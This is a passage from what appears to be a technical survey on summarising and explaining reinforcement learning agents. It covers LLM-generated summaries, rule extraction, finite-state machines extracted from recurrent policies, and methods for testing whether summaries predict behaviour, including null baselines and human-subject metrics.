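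The model, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote ten candidate summaries. A second model turned each one into a vector, and the researchers kept the candidate that ranked fifth in closeness to the average vector. The preprint of *From Actions to Words* explains that the closest candidates tend to be generic, while the furthest contain more details. This makes a single odd summary less likely to be chosen, but it does not prevent an error that most of the ten share.

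They tested seven agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with doors, keys and hazards, and two in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The Crafter runs were too long for one prompt, so the model summarised each of five runs separately and then summarised the summaries. The second stage cannot recover details dropped in the first.

To check SySLLM's summaries, the researchers recruited six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning. Three of them watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries, following much the same instructions as the model. The researchers then split every summary into separate points and compared them, giving full credit for a match and half credit for a partial one. Recall, the share of the experts' points that SySLLM also made, averaged 0.840. Precision, the share of SySLLM's points that the experts supported, averaged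 0.839. To measure precision, the researchers also asked the experts whether they agreed with the points that only SySLLM had made.

The text's precision was 0.839, so it lost about a sixth of the available credit, and it lost nearly a quarter for an agent that dodges moving obstacles. The researchers nevertheless conclude that invented content was minimal. Their example of an invention is the claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which all the experts rejected. The log could not have supported it, because checking is not an action the agent can take.

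A summary can also agree with experts who saw a two-minute video without agreeing with the log. *From Actions to Words* compares some claims with performance figures too, but this can miss errors. One claim in the paper is that an agent "jumps" a gap in a strip of lava. MiniGrid has no jump action, and the agent walks through the opening. The paper lists the claim as consistent with the data because the agent succeeded in every run. The wording may just be loose, but a success rate doesn't measure how an agent succeeded.

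Two of the nine agents acted at random, as a null baseline. The model passed the main test by describing both as having no real strategy. However, it also listed "predictable behavior" for the random agent in Crafter and partly attributed the agent's failed crafting to a lack of understanding. The agent's actions were not predictable, although its poor results may have been. The experts gave this summary the highest precision of all, 0.929.

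Another baseline would give the model the same prompt with no log, or with another agent's log, to test how much of the text comes from the original log. The prompt describes the task, so the model could infer from that description alone that a successful agent opens the red door before the blue one.

The researchers also compared the text with video clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text. In a second task, participants read a summary or watched clips, then picked out the matching agent from three short videos. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text and clips for any of the three agents tested, and the odds ratios in the preprint fell on both sides of 1 (0.58, 0.76 and 1.39). For one agent, people who read the text were nonetheless significantly more confident.

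One participant wrote that the text had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. The agent is a neural network and contains no such code. The participant had mistaken a description of its behaviour for an account of its mechanism. To address invented content, the researchers propose attaching clips from the log to each claim. The clips would help readers check descriptions, but would not stop them from mistaking those descriptions for accounts of the mechanism.

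### Explaining single decisions in words

*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on a narrower task. Each model received a state, the agent's action and a list of how much each input had contributed to that choice, and had to explain the action. The test used two agents, one that balanced a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and one that flew a spacecraft (Lunar Lander).

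They compared three methods. The first was a single prompt with guidance on reasoning. In the second, a model repeatedly criticised and rewrote its explanation and kept the best version. In the third, they fine-tuned three of the models on 500 examples per task. For 15 states per task, experts scored the explanations from 0 to 2 for *soundness*, meaning that the explanation gets the physics right and connects the action to the agent's goal.

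| Model, Lunar Lander | Single prompt | Repeated rewriting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | not tested |

These models date from 2024. One of them, o1-preview, is trained to reason before answering and got a perfect score, which suggests that better models make few mistakes of this kind. But a sound explanation can still be wrong about the agent. For example, firing the left engine may correct a tilt, but the network may have fired it for some other reason.

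Belouadah and colleagues address this with a second score, called fidelity, which measures whether the explanation uses the inputs that contributed most according to the list. Elsewhere in this report, fidelity means whether an explanation predicts the agent's actions. The models had the list in their prompts, so a high score shows mainly that they used what they were given. If the list is wrong about the network, an explanation that is faithful to the list will be wrong too.

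Three language models acting as judges gave the same soundness score as the experts 76% of the time on Lunar Lander. A judge that always gave full marks would have agreed almost as often, because the experts gave full marks in 70% to 75% of cases. But weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.63, so the judges were doing more than guessing the most common score.

### Turning sentences into rules that run

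SySLLM's summary describes a short-sighted MiniGrid agent as going forward until it meets an obstacle, then turning, following a "right-wall method". A programmer could write this as the rule "if the cell ahead is free, go forward; otherwise turn right". The rule gives one action for every observation, so anyone can compare it with what the agent does next or use it to play in the agent's place. A programmer couldn't write such a rule for the claim that an agent identifies keys effectively, because no particular action would contradict it.

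A programmer who translates a written rule into code has to fill gaps in the text, such as whether the rule still applies when a key is in view. If the rule then fails, the translation may be at fault. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* avoids this problem by evaluating policies written in answer set programming, a logic language that a computer can run directly.

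In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) still write the explanations in English but automate the translation. They use a language model only to turn a user's question into a database query. When they tried using language models to write the explanations, the models left out some of the data and made errors in presenting the rest.

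Their method first converts each number in the agent's state into a level such as "low" or "high". For each action, it clusters the states in which the agent took that action, keeps the most frequent ones, and collects the levels they share. A template turns these levels into text such as "I do this action when throughput is low and tilt is high". The same conditions then become weighted rules.

The best weighting was the share of times the agent took the action when the condition held. For example, if a condition holds 100 times and the agent pushes right 70 times and left 30 times, the condition may appear in the explanations of both actions, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If no other rule applies, the rules then always select right. When a state matches no condition, the rules use the nearest one.

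Terra and colleagues ran the rules on Cartpole, Lunar Lander, a simulated mobile network where agents tilt antennas, and MountainCar, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. They measured how often the rules gave the logged action and how much reward following them earned.

| Task and rules | Same action as the agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, thresholds from decision trees | 74.0% | 14.7% of the best result |
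| Cartpole, thresholds at the median | 72.4% | 20.1% of the best result |
| MountainCar, two levels | 87.9% | −69.7 (−100 is failure) |
| MountainCar, five levels | 91.6% | −68.8 |
| MountainCar, six levels | 90.5% | −81.7 |
| Antennas, two levels | 70.4% | 10.88 (the agent earned 11.08) |
| Antennas, six levels | 80.2% | 10.10 |

Rules can agree with the agent on most steps and still perform badly. On Cartpole, a few wrong pushes probably tip the pole to angles that the trained agent never let it reach, which the log therefore doesn't cover. The rules that copied the agent more closely also sometimes got less reward, as with the antennas. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (2020) argues that replacing an agent and explaining it are separate projects. A faithful summary should reproduce any mistakes the agent makes, so rules that avoid them explain the agent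 less well even though they make a better controller.

The agreement figures are also a weaker test than they look, because Terra and colleagues built and scored the rules on the same 10,000 steps. The reward tests are stricter, since the rules' own actions affect which states come next. But these tests used only ten episodes per setting, with random seeds that also appear in the log. For the antennas, the reward of a policy that never tilts them would be a useful baseline.

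The conversion loses information at several points. Coarse levels can remove the distinction an action depends on. With two levels, Hayes and Shah's method produced no explanations for Cartpole or MountainCar, because every combination of "high" and "low" occurred with at least one of the actions. Dropping infrequent states improved agreement overall, but left an average of 27.6% of logged states matching no condition on Lunar Lander with median thresholds.

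The rules also lose the order of events, because they base each action only on the current state. For example, they would send the plate-carrying robot out of the hall by the same door every time if they had no record of its load. To reproduce behaviour that depends on earlier steps, a summary has to keep some information about those steps, as an agent's own memory does.

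## Extracting a state machine from a policy with memory

An agent needs memory when the same observation calls for different actions, as the hall does for a plate-carrying robot that can't sense its load. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, give another example, in which an agent should reach a goal with probability at least 0.9 but three places all look "blue" to it. If it goes up whenever it sees blue, it reaches the goal with probability one third. It can meet the target by alternating between up and down, which only requires remembering which it did last.

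Many agents keep their memory in a *recurrent neural network*. At each step, the network extracts features from the observation and combines them with its previous hidden state to produce a new one, which it uses to choose an action. The hidden state is a list of unlabelled numbers, so people can't tell from it what the agent remembers. One way to make the memory readable is to convert the network into a machine with a limited number of memory states.

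### Moore machines

The machines in Edward Moore's 1956 paper are now called *Moore machines*. In one that describes an agent, each state is labelled with an action, and the table of next states has an entry for each observation. The plate-carrying robot needs only two states, "out" for heading towards the dining room and "back" for returning. Observing the dining room switches the state from "out" to "back", and observing the kitchen switches it from "back" to "out". Observing the hall leaves the state unchanged, so the robot keeps going in the same direction.

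### Quantised bottleneck insertion

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract a Moore machine from a trained network by *quantised bottleneck insertion*. They run the agent and record its features and hidden state at every step. They then train two autoencoders, one for features and one for hidden states. In each, the encoder rounds its outputs to −1, 0 or 1 before the decoder reconstructs the input. For example, (0.9, −0.1, −0.8) becomes (1, 0, −1).

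Before rounding, each number passes through the function

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x),

which is flat at zero. The usual tanh function is steep there, so few numbers would settle near 0. Rounding also blocks the gradients that training relies on, so the training algorithm treats it as if it left the numbers unchanged when calculating gradients.

Koul and colleagues then insert both autoencoders into the network, so that features and hidden states pass through the rounding step before the network uses them. With perfect reconstruction, the agent would behave exactly as before. If reconstruction errors lower the score, they fine-tune the modified network on the original network's runs to match its action probabilities.

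The modified network has a finite number of memory states. A code of 64 three-valued numbers has 3^64 possible values, or about 3 × 10^30, but an agent playing the video game Pong used only about 380. To fill in the transition table, Koul and colleagues run the modified network and record each state, the observation code that follows, and the resulting state and action.

The last step, *minimisation*, merges states to get the smallest machine that fits the table. Suppose the plate-carrying robot's table has four states: leaving the kitchen, crossing the hall with a plate, leaving the dining room, and crossing the hall without one. In the log, only one observation follows each state, so eight of the twelve cells are blank. "Leaving the kitchen" and "crossing the hall with a plate" have the same action, and their rows don't conflict, because each row is blank where the other has an entry. The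 algorithm merges them, then merges the other two in the same way, which produces the two-state machine.

When the table is complete, as in Moore's equivalence result, the smallest machine is unique apart from its state labels, but if some entries are blank, several machines can be equally small. They all fit the log, but they may differ on combinations of state and observation that never occurred in it.

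### Tests with a known answer

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of their Mode Counter environment, for which they knew the correct state machine. In each version, the agent must choose the action that matches the current mode, which is one of four.

- **Amnesia.** Every observation reveals the mode, so memory is useless.
- **Blind.** The observations reveal nothing, but the modes follow a fixed schedule, so the agent has to count steps.
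- **Tracker.** The observation reveals the mode only when a new mode begins, so the agent needs both observations and memory.

They trained a network on each version by imitating the best policy, then extracted machines with four combinations of bottleneck sizes. Eleven of the twelve extractions gave the smallest correct machine. For Blind, this machine had ten states and a single observation symbol, which correctly showed that the agent ignored its observations. The exception was Tracker with the smallest bottlenecks, where the modified network was right 98% of the time and its minimal machine had 50 states instead of 10.

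The Tomita grammars, seven standard rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s, gave similar results. One rule, which accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, needs four states. A 16-number bottleneck recovered the right machine, but an 8-number bottleneck gave a network with 96% accuracy and a machine with 115 states. A small copying error can therefore produce a much larger machine. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) avoids rounding by merging states directly, and reports faithful machines for all seven grammars.

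### Atari games

Koul and colleagues then applied their method to six Atari video games, for which the correct state machines were unknown. The ranges in the table cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes.

| Game | Original score | Score after quantising and any fine-tuning | States before minimising | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
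| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The lower score in Breakout came largely from a rare event. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The original network pressed it, but the modified one did not, and time ran out.

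The Pong machine that Koul and colleagues display has one state per action, and the current observation alone determines the next state. They conclude that the policy needs no memory. In Freeway, the agent always moves up. In Bowling, it plays an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, ignoring the screen. They call such a policy *open-loop*, meaning that its actions depend only on the time step.

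The evidence is unusually strong for Bowling, where every frame had the same code. The decoder therefore passed the same features to the rest of the network at every step, yet the score stayed at 60 without fine-tuning. This means the agent did not need differences between frames to get its score.

### What minimisation hides

Two of the original researchers later re-examined the method in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021). They had found the minimal machines very hard to interpret, because minimisation merges states that a person would consider unrelated. For example, in MsPacman, frames with a ghost right next to the player and frames with no threat nearby all lead out of the same state.

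They went back to the unminimised machines and looked for *decision points*, the states from which the next state depends on the observation. In Boxing, the unminimised machine had 1,097 states and no decision points, so it went through its states in a fixed order. All 14 states of the minimal machine were decision points. Merging states had removed the machine's record of its place in the sequence, so it had to use the observations instead.

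This casts doubt on the claim that the Pong policy is memoryless. Before minimisation, the Pong machines had nearly as many observation codes as states, so most codes probably occurred at only one point in the sequence. Either such a code or the machine's current state is enough to identify the next action. Because the algorithm minimises the number of states, the resulting machine uses observations instead of memory wherever either would work. The log fits a policy that needs no memory, but it may fit one that needs no observations equally well, as happened with the two agents in the corridor.

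### Decision points in Pong

An unminimised machine with hundreds of states is too big to read, so Danesh and colleagues simplify the drawing without changing the machine. They replace an unbranched run of states with one arrow, unroll loops that involve no real choice, combine parallel arrows, and hide opening and closing steps in which actions have no effect. The simplified graph of their 384-state Pong machine showed one decision point, but their results table lists two, perhaps because the other fell in the hidden opening steps.

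The machine reaches this decision point once per round and then enters one of three loops. To find what determines the choice, Danesh and colleagues use *differential attention*, which compares two frames that lead to different branches. They take the numbers in the observation code that differ between the frames, using their values before rounding. A method called integrated gradients then gradually changes one frame into the other and adds up each pixel's influence on each of these numbers along the way. If a number is 0.9 for one frame and −0.7 for the other, the pixels' contributions add up to 1.6. Averaging the sizes of the contributions over all the differing numbers gives a map of the pixels that matter most to the choice.

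For Pong, the map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. The two frames were almost identical, and Danesh and colleagues traced the difference to the ball's starting position, which varies very slightly between odd and even rounds. They saw no strategic reason to treat those rounds differently, so a viewer could wrongly conclude from the map that the agent was planning its shot.

### Functional pruning

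Danesh and colleagues test whether such a branch matters by removing it, which they call *functional pruning*. At each decision point, they cut the least-used branch and send the machine down the most-used one instead. If the score doesn't fall by more than a set tolerance, they make the cut permanent. They then try the next branch.

| Task | Decision points | After pruning | Score | Score after pruning | Decision points in minimal machine |
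|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 4 |
| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 3 |
| Boxing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 14 |
| Breakout | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 | 11 |
| MsPacman | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 | 9 |
| SeaQuest | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 | 11 |
| CartPole | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 | 2 |
| Acrobot | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 | 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 | 19 |

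The table gives results for one of two bottleneck sizes for each task. It uses the smaller size for CartPole and Acrobot because the results for the larger size contain an error: they list 79 decision points among Acrobot's 42 states, which is impossible.

Pruning reduced all seven Atari machines to fixed sequences of actions. The three control tasks involve randomness, and their machines kept some decision points. In CartPole, the pruned machine mostly switches between pushing left and right, according to the pole's speed and angle. In Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing itself up, the machine also switches between two opposite pushes. In Lunar Lander, pruning removed only 19 of the 249 decision points, so the agent's observations mattered to its score.

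Some details of the extracted machine depend on the bottleneck's size. With the smaller bottleneck, the Pong machine had no decision points even before pruning, so the branch for odd and even rounds did not appear. The Bowling machines differ greatly between the two papers even with bottlenecks of the same size. Koul and colleagues found 49 states and one observation code, while Danesh and colleagues found 630 states and 552 codes. Both machines scored 60, and both groups concluded that the score does not depend on the observations. That conclusion is much safer than any interpretation of an individual state.

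### What pruning shows

A machine can lose its branches to pruning and still get the same score in the same game, but this doesn't show that the original network ignored its observations. Danesh and colleagues compare the Pong machine to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes to a shop by checking whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The check determines the route but doesn't affect how well the trip goes. In MsPacman, pruning raised the score by 20 points, so the pruned machine must have acted differently at some point.

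The games were also deterministic, so replaying the list of actions from any run gives the same score, even if the agent watched the ball closely during that run. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that such lists always exist, but argue that a network doesn't have to learn one and that theirs did not, since most of the machines branched before pruning. This is a fair point, but it means that the Atari results mainly show what an agent needs to do to get the score.

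A comparison agent would help show whether the result comes from the game or the network. It could be a program that moves the paddle towards the ball, with a machine extracted from it and pruned in the same deterministic version of Pong. If pruning also removed all of this machine's decision points without lowering the score, then pruning would not show whether an agent watches the ball.

Weak play doesn't seem to explain the results. Danesh and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second training algorithm, R2D2, whose agents scored at least 381,000 in SeaQuest, compared with 2,580 for the first agent. Pruning again removed every decision point in all seven games. (They write that R2D2 did better in every environment, but in Bowling it scored 18 or 19, compared with 60.)

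### Which network the machine describes

The state machine describes the network modified with autoencoders, which may differ from the original. In Pong the two networks may be similar, because inserting the autoencoders lowered the score only from 21 to 20, and fine-tuning restored it. In Breakout, inserting them lowered the score from 773 to between 25 and 85, and fine-tuning raised it only to between 377 and 423. A machine extracted from the fine-tuned Breakout network can't explain how the original scored at least 350 points more.

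Equal scores don't guarantee equal behaviour either. For Atari, Koul and colleagues report only scores, not how often the two networks choose the same action.

The fine-tuning method matters too. Koul and colleagues trained the modified network to copy the original, but Lu and Liu (*A²*, 2019) fine-tuned theirs by reinforcement learning. Their agent keeps an underwater platform in place against forces stronger than its thrusters. Quantising its observations and actions made performance 31% worse, and further training reduced that drop to about 10%. Because this training rewarded good control rather than similarity to the original, the network could have recovered by learning a different strategy.

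In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen (1993) warned that extraction can produce illusory state machines when a network is sensitive to small differences. Suppose two hidden values, 0.30 and 0.31, both round to 0, and the network triples the gap between them at each step. After four steps, the gap is 0.81, and the values may round to different numbers. An observer who treated them as one state would miss the difference that later separated them. Bottleneck insertion removes this problem from the modified network because rounding erases the gap at every step. But if the original network used such small differences, the extracted machine leaves out part of that network's memory. Researchers can test for this by intervening on the original network's hidden state.

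### Random environments and later controllers

Minimisation is also riskier when the environment is random. It left the scores unchanged in the deterministic games, but in Lunar Lander the minimal machine scored 147, compared with 204.9 for the machine it came from, although the two were supposed to be equivalent. A likely reason is that new runs produce combinations of state and observation that were blank in the table, and the minimal machine's entries for them are guesses.

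Danesh and colleagues also tried Atari games with randomness added. The runs shared some states, but most states appeared in only one run, so there was no compact machine to read. They suggest that the quantisation or the later analysis may be inadequate, or that the network may have stored many fixed action patterns and may respond to each new situation with the nearest one. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

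Lu and Liu had the same difficulty with their underwater platform. In 400 runs of 200 steps, they found 16,931 hidden states, so the agent visited each state fewer than five times on average. Minimisation left 114 states and 2,047 observations, which they still found nearly impossible to interpret, so they kept only the six states that appeared in at least 17 of 20 runs. In 14 of those runs, the agent settled into a cycle among these six states, nearly always with its thrusters at full power. But the disturbing forces rose and fell regularly and exceeded the thrusters' limit by 30% to 50%, so any controller that pushed back as hard as it could would probably cycle in much the same way.

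*Program Machine Policy* (2023) applies the method to an agent that switches between short readable programs, to show when the agent switches. The size of the bottleneck sets the tradeoff between simplicity and performance. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extends extraction to transformers, which have no recurrent hidden state. It builds the machine from the network's outputs on chosen input strings, but it does this for formal languages, not reinforcement learning policies.

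Carr and colleagues extract a state machine, which they call a *finite-state controller*, to get guarantees. They combine it with an exact model of the environment so that a program can calculate the probability of reaching the goal. If the probability is too low, they check how random the controller's choices are in the situations that caused the failure. Nearly random choices suggest that the network needs more training, while wrong choices made with high probability suggest that the controller needs more memory. In the "blue" example, the failing controller always goes up, and adding a second memory state solves the problem. The guarantee covers the controller, not the network, so it is useful only if the controller replaces the network.

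Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identify three weaknesses in the bottleneck of Koul and colleagues. The number of possible memory states grows exponentially with the length of the code, the memory can't change at random, and the way training handles rounding biases the gradients. They instead train a separate network, with the number of memory states chosen in advance, to copy the agent's recorded actions. They never look at the original network's hidden state, so a close match is evidence about that network's behaviour but not its mechanism.

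These controllers can be very small. On a problem called Evade, the trained network reached its goal with probability 0.85, and a controller with three memory states did so with probability 0.84. On some harder problems, where one policy has to work in many versions of the environment, the controllers did noticeably worse than the networks. On one of these problems, the copying network matched the original after Hudák and colleagues removed its memory limit, so the limit had caused the gap.

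A controller with few memory states can still be unreadable. Evade has about 158,000 possible observations, and the controller needs an entry for each combination of observation and memory state. A controller with three memory states could therefore have up to 474,000 entries.

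## Testing whether the summary predicts behaviour

An analyst can use a graph, a formula, a state machine or a precise enough sentence to predict what the agent will do next. The easiest way to test a summary is to compare those predictions with new runs, but several of the summaries described so far were never tested this way.

### Scoring predictions on new episodes

The analyst sets aside whole episodes at random before building the summary. Setting aside single steps is not enough, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical, and a summary built from steps 41 and 43 will rarely be wrong about step 42. The analyst must use only the remaining episodes to choose any setting that depends on the data, such as the window length or the number of clusters. In a deterministic game, the held-out episodes may be exact copies of the others, so the analyst should check that they differ and vary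 the starting positions if they don't.

At each step of a held-out episode, the summary predicts the next symbol or action from the history so far. Predicting actions is safer when the alphabet is coarse. The simplest score is agreement, the share of steps on which the prediction matches what the agent did.

Suppose a delivery robot goes forward on 880 of 1,000 held-out steps and turns on the other 120. Two summaries each predict its action correctly on 90% of those steps.

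| Summary | Forward steps predicted (of 880) | Turns predicted (of 120) | Agreement | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always forward" | 880 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| Summary A | 880 | 20 | 90% | 58% |
| Summary B | 810 | 90 | 90% | 84% |

A rule that never predicts a turn gets 88%, so 90% agreement is almost uninformative. Summary A correctly predicts one turn in six. Summary B correctly predicts three in four, with 70 false alarms, and would be much more useful to someone who has to stay out of the robot's way.

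Agreement also doesn't measure how much probability a summary gives to each action. Many graphs and rules provide these probabilities, which can be scored with the *log-likelihood*, the average over all steps of the natural logarithm of the probability that the summary gave to the action the agent took. A perfect forecast scores 0, and all others score less. For the delivery robot, a constant forecast of 88% forward and 12% turn scores −0.37. If summary A always gives its preferred action a probability of 98%, it scores −0.41, which is worse than the constant forecast, because it gave 98% to the wrong action on 100 steps. With a probability of 90% it would score −0.33. A rule that gives its action a probability of 1 scores minus infinity after a single mistake, so the analyst should first estimate the rule's error rate on a separate set of episodes.

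Steps within an episode are not independent, so 10,000 steps from 20 episodes are weaker evidence than 10,000 independent steps. To estimate the margin of error, the analyst can draw 20 episodes at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and recompute the score. Doing this a thousand times shows how much the score varies.

### Errors at decisive steps

A summary can predict an agent's actions better than every simple rule and still get the most important ones wrong. Suppose a rover takes 100 steps to reach its base. It steers left, right and straight about equally often, and it passes two forks where the wrong branch is a dead end. One summary predicts the wrong branch at both forks and the correct action everywhere else. It agrees with the rover on 98% of steps, but a rover that followed it would never reach the base. Another summary gets both forks right and is slightly wrong about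 the steering on ten other steps. A rover that followed this one would arrive every time, even though the summary's agreement is only 90%.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, studied neural networks that learned to steer a simulated car by copying an expert. Each network's prediction error on recorded driving was only weakly related to how well it drove, and networks with identical errors could drive very differently. They suggest that errors that vary randomly from moment to moment make a car weave slightly, while a steady error to one side makes it crash. Errors on images from side-facing cameras predicted driving quality better than errors on front-camera images, perhaps because the side views resemble what a car sees once it has drifted off course. The held-out episodes used to test a summary should likewise include some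 in which the agent recovers from a disturbance.

Later work has similar findings. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that a traffic prediction program's accuracy on recorded data does not reliably predict how well a car drives when using it. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) studies world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Across 55 models, success at planning had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total prediction error and −0.84 with errors that affect decisions. Two models with total errors of 0.151 and 0.152 succeeded 97% and 37% of the time, respectively. These figures don't carry over to summaries, because world models predict the environment and not the agent, but a summary's average score can also hide decisive errors.

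An analyst who has the agent's action values can give decisive steps more weight. Milani and colleagues describe VIPER, which chooses training data for a decision tree according to how critical each state is. It measures this as the state's value minus the value of the worst action there. The analyst can weight each step in the agreement score by the same difference. If the difference is 1 for the rover at a fork and 0.01 elsewhere, the first summary's agreement falls from 98% to 33%, and the second's rises from 90% to 97%. A disastrous action that the agent would never consider can distort these weights, as it can the importance scores in HIGHLIGHTS.

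### Running the summary in the agent's place

A more direct test is to let the summary choose the actions, from the same starting positions as the agent, and compare their returns. This test is harder to pass because each mistake changes the states that follow. A summary that errs at random on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. After an error, it may reach states that the agent never visited, and Milani and colleagues caution that a policy learned by imitation may not cope with new situations. To find where their choices differ, the analyst can feed the observations from the summary's run to the trained agent and record the actions it would have chosen.

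Because equal returns don't guarantee equal behaviour, the analyst should report returns and agreement together.

### Null baselines

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of statistical tests. The paper argues that research on neural networks has similar problems and cites several methods that produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

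Its basic remedy is to run the same analysis on many null versions of the system and count how many score at least as well as the real one. If *k* out of *B* null versions do, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 null versions match the real score, p is about 0.04. With twenty null versions, p is just below 0.05 if none matches the real score.

Each null run has to repeat the whole analysis, including any search. An analyst who tests 2,000 patterns at the 5% level should expect about 100 to appear significant even if none is real. A fair test compares the best pattern in the real log with the best pattern in each null log.

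One of the paper's experiments shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Simple classifiers sorted film reviews into positive and negative using the internal activity of a language model, BERT. They did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained network, but not significantly better at any layer than they did at the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A likely reason, which the paper gives for a similar result about grammar, is that the input already contains much of the information and some of it survives a pass through random layers. Similarly, a predictable environment can make a summary of an agent look better than it is.

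For trajectories, three null baselines are especially useful.

| Baseline | What it preserves | What an equally strong pattern would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled segments | How often each type of segment occurs and how long it lasts | The order of the segments doesn't matter |
| Random policy | The environment | The environment produces the pattern without a learned policy |
| Untrained network | The environment and the network's design | The pattern doesn't depend on training |

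The analyst should shuffle segments within each episode and use only orders in which neighbouring segments have different symbols. Otherwise the real log will differ from the shuffled ones merely because a segment, by definition, ends when the symbol changes. An untrained network, unlike a random policy, may respond to each observation in a fixed but arbitrary way and so fall into a loop, which an extraction method could turn into a neat state machine.

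Raw agreement is a poor score for comparing these policies. An untrained network that always picks the same action is perfectly predictable and a policy that picks at random is hardly predictable, but neither has learned anything. Better measures are how much a summary improves on the best constant forecast for the same log, or how often a specific pattern occurs, such as slowing down before a door.

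The claims Alicioglu and Sun (2024) make in *Use Bag-of-Patterns Approach to Explore Learned Behaviors of Reinforcement Learning* would benefit from such baselines. They trained two Pong agents with different algorithms, used SAX to turn each step of play into a five-letter pattern, and looked for recurring patterns. The winning agent scored 18 of its 21 points in one game, and 20 of 21 in another, when the ball followed one path and the paddle stayed in one region. They call this a learned strategy, "defensive mode", and describe the losing agent's more varied movements as hesitation.

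The striking scores come from two games per agent, and Alicioglu and Sun did not test whether the patterns predict play in further games. An untrained network might also leave its paddle in one place for long stretches. The losing agent's algorithm chooses actions partly at random, which would produce varied movements without hesitation. Recording an untrained agent would test the first possibility, and making the losing agent always take its most probable action would test the second.

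### Repeating the analysis

Repeating an analysis with a new random seed or different settings can produce a graph with different nodes that makes the same predictions. Comparing the diagrams can therefore mislead, and it is better to compare their predictions on the same held-out steps. Two summaries that each agree with the agent on 90% of steps can disagree with each other on as many as one step in five. When several incompatible explanations fit equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily. The steps where these explanations disagree are also good places to experiment.

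Training the agent again from a new random seed helps test claims about the training algorithm, for example that it tends to produce hesitant players. Testing such a claim requires several agents trained this way. If a second agent behaves differently, the summary of the first may still be right.

Stable results can still be wrong, because a method may produce the same artefact every time. For example, clustering overlapping windows yields smooth waves even from very different time series.

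### Why ratings do not measure understanding

A summary that predicts well when a computer applies it may be useless to a person. Researchers who test explanations on people often ask participants how satisfied or confident they feel, or how well they think they understand the agent. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that these ratings record opinions rather than whether the explanation works in practice. The answers may also depend on the participants and the wording of the questions.

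Readers usually can't check a summary against the agent, so a clear but false one can get high ratings. Milani and colleagues warn that plausible but invalid explanations may increase unjustified trust in an agent. Even accurate summaries can get high ratings without improving people's performance. Most participants in SySLLM's user study preferred its text to video clips, but the text did not make them significantly better at identifying agents.

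Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure whether an explanation changes what people can do. They compare several tasks for people debugging an agent.

| What participants work out | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's next action | Easy to check in any environment | May be easy to guess, and explains little about long tasks |
| The agent's overall goal, from a list | Easy to measure | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
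| The agent's next sub-goal | Informative about long tasks | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| A change to the situation that would alter the action | Easy to check in any environment | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |

Each task can test only some kinds of explanation. For instance, asking people to predict the next action is pointless if the explanation names it. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a condition with no explanation, to show how well people do by guessing. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) gave 33 of its 70 participants no explanation and mainly measured how accurately people could recognise why an agent had failed. *xSRL* (2024) recruited 270 people and asked whether an agent would reach its goal safely. The study used three safe and three unsafe agents, so someone who always answered "yes" would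 be right half the time.

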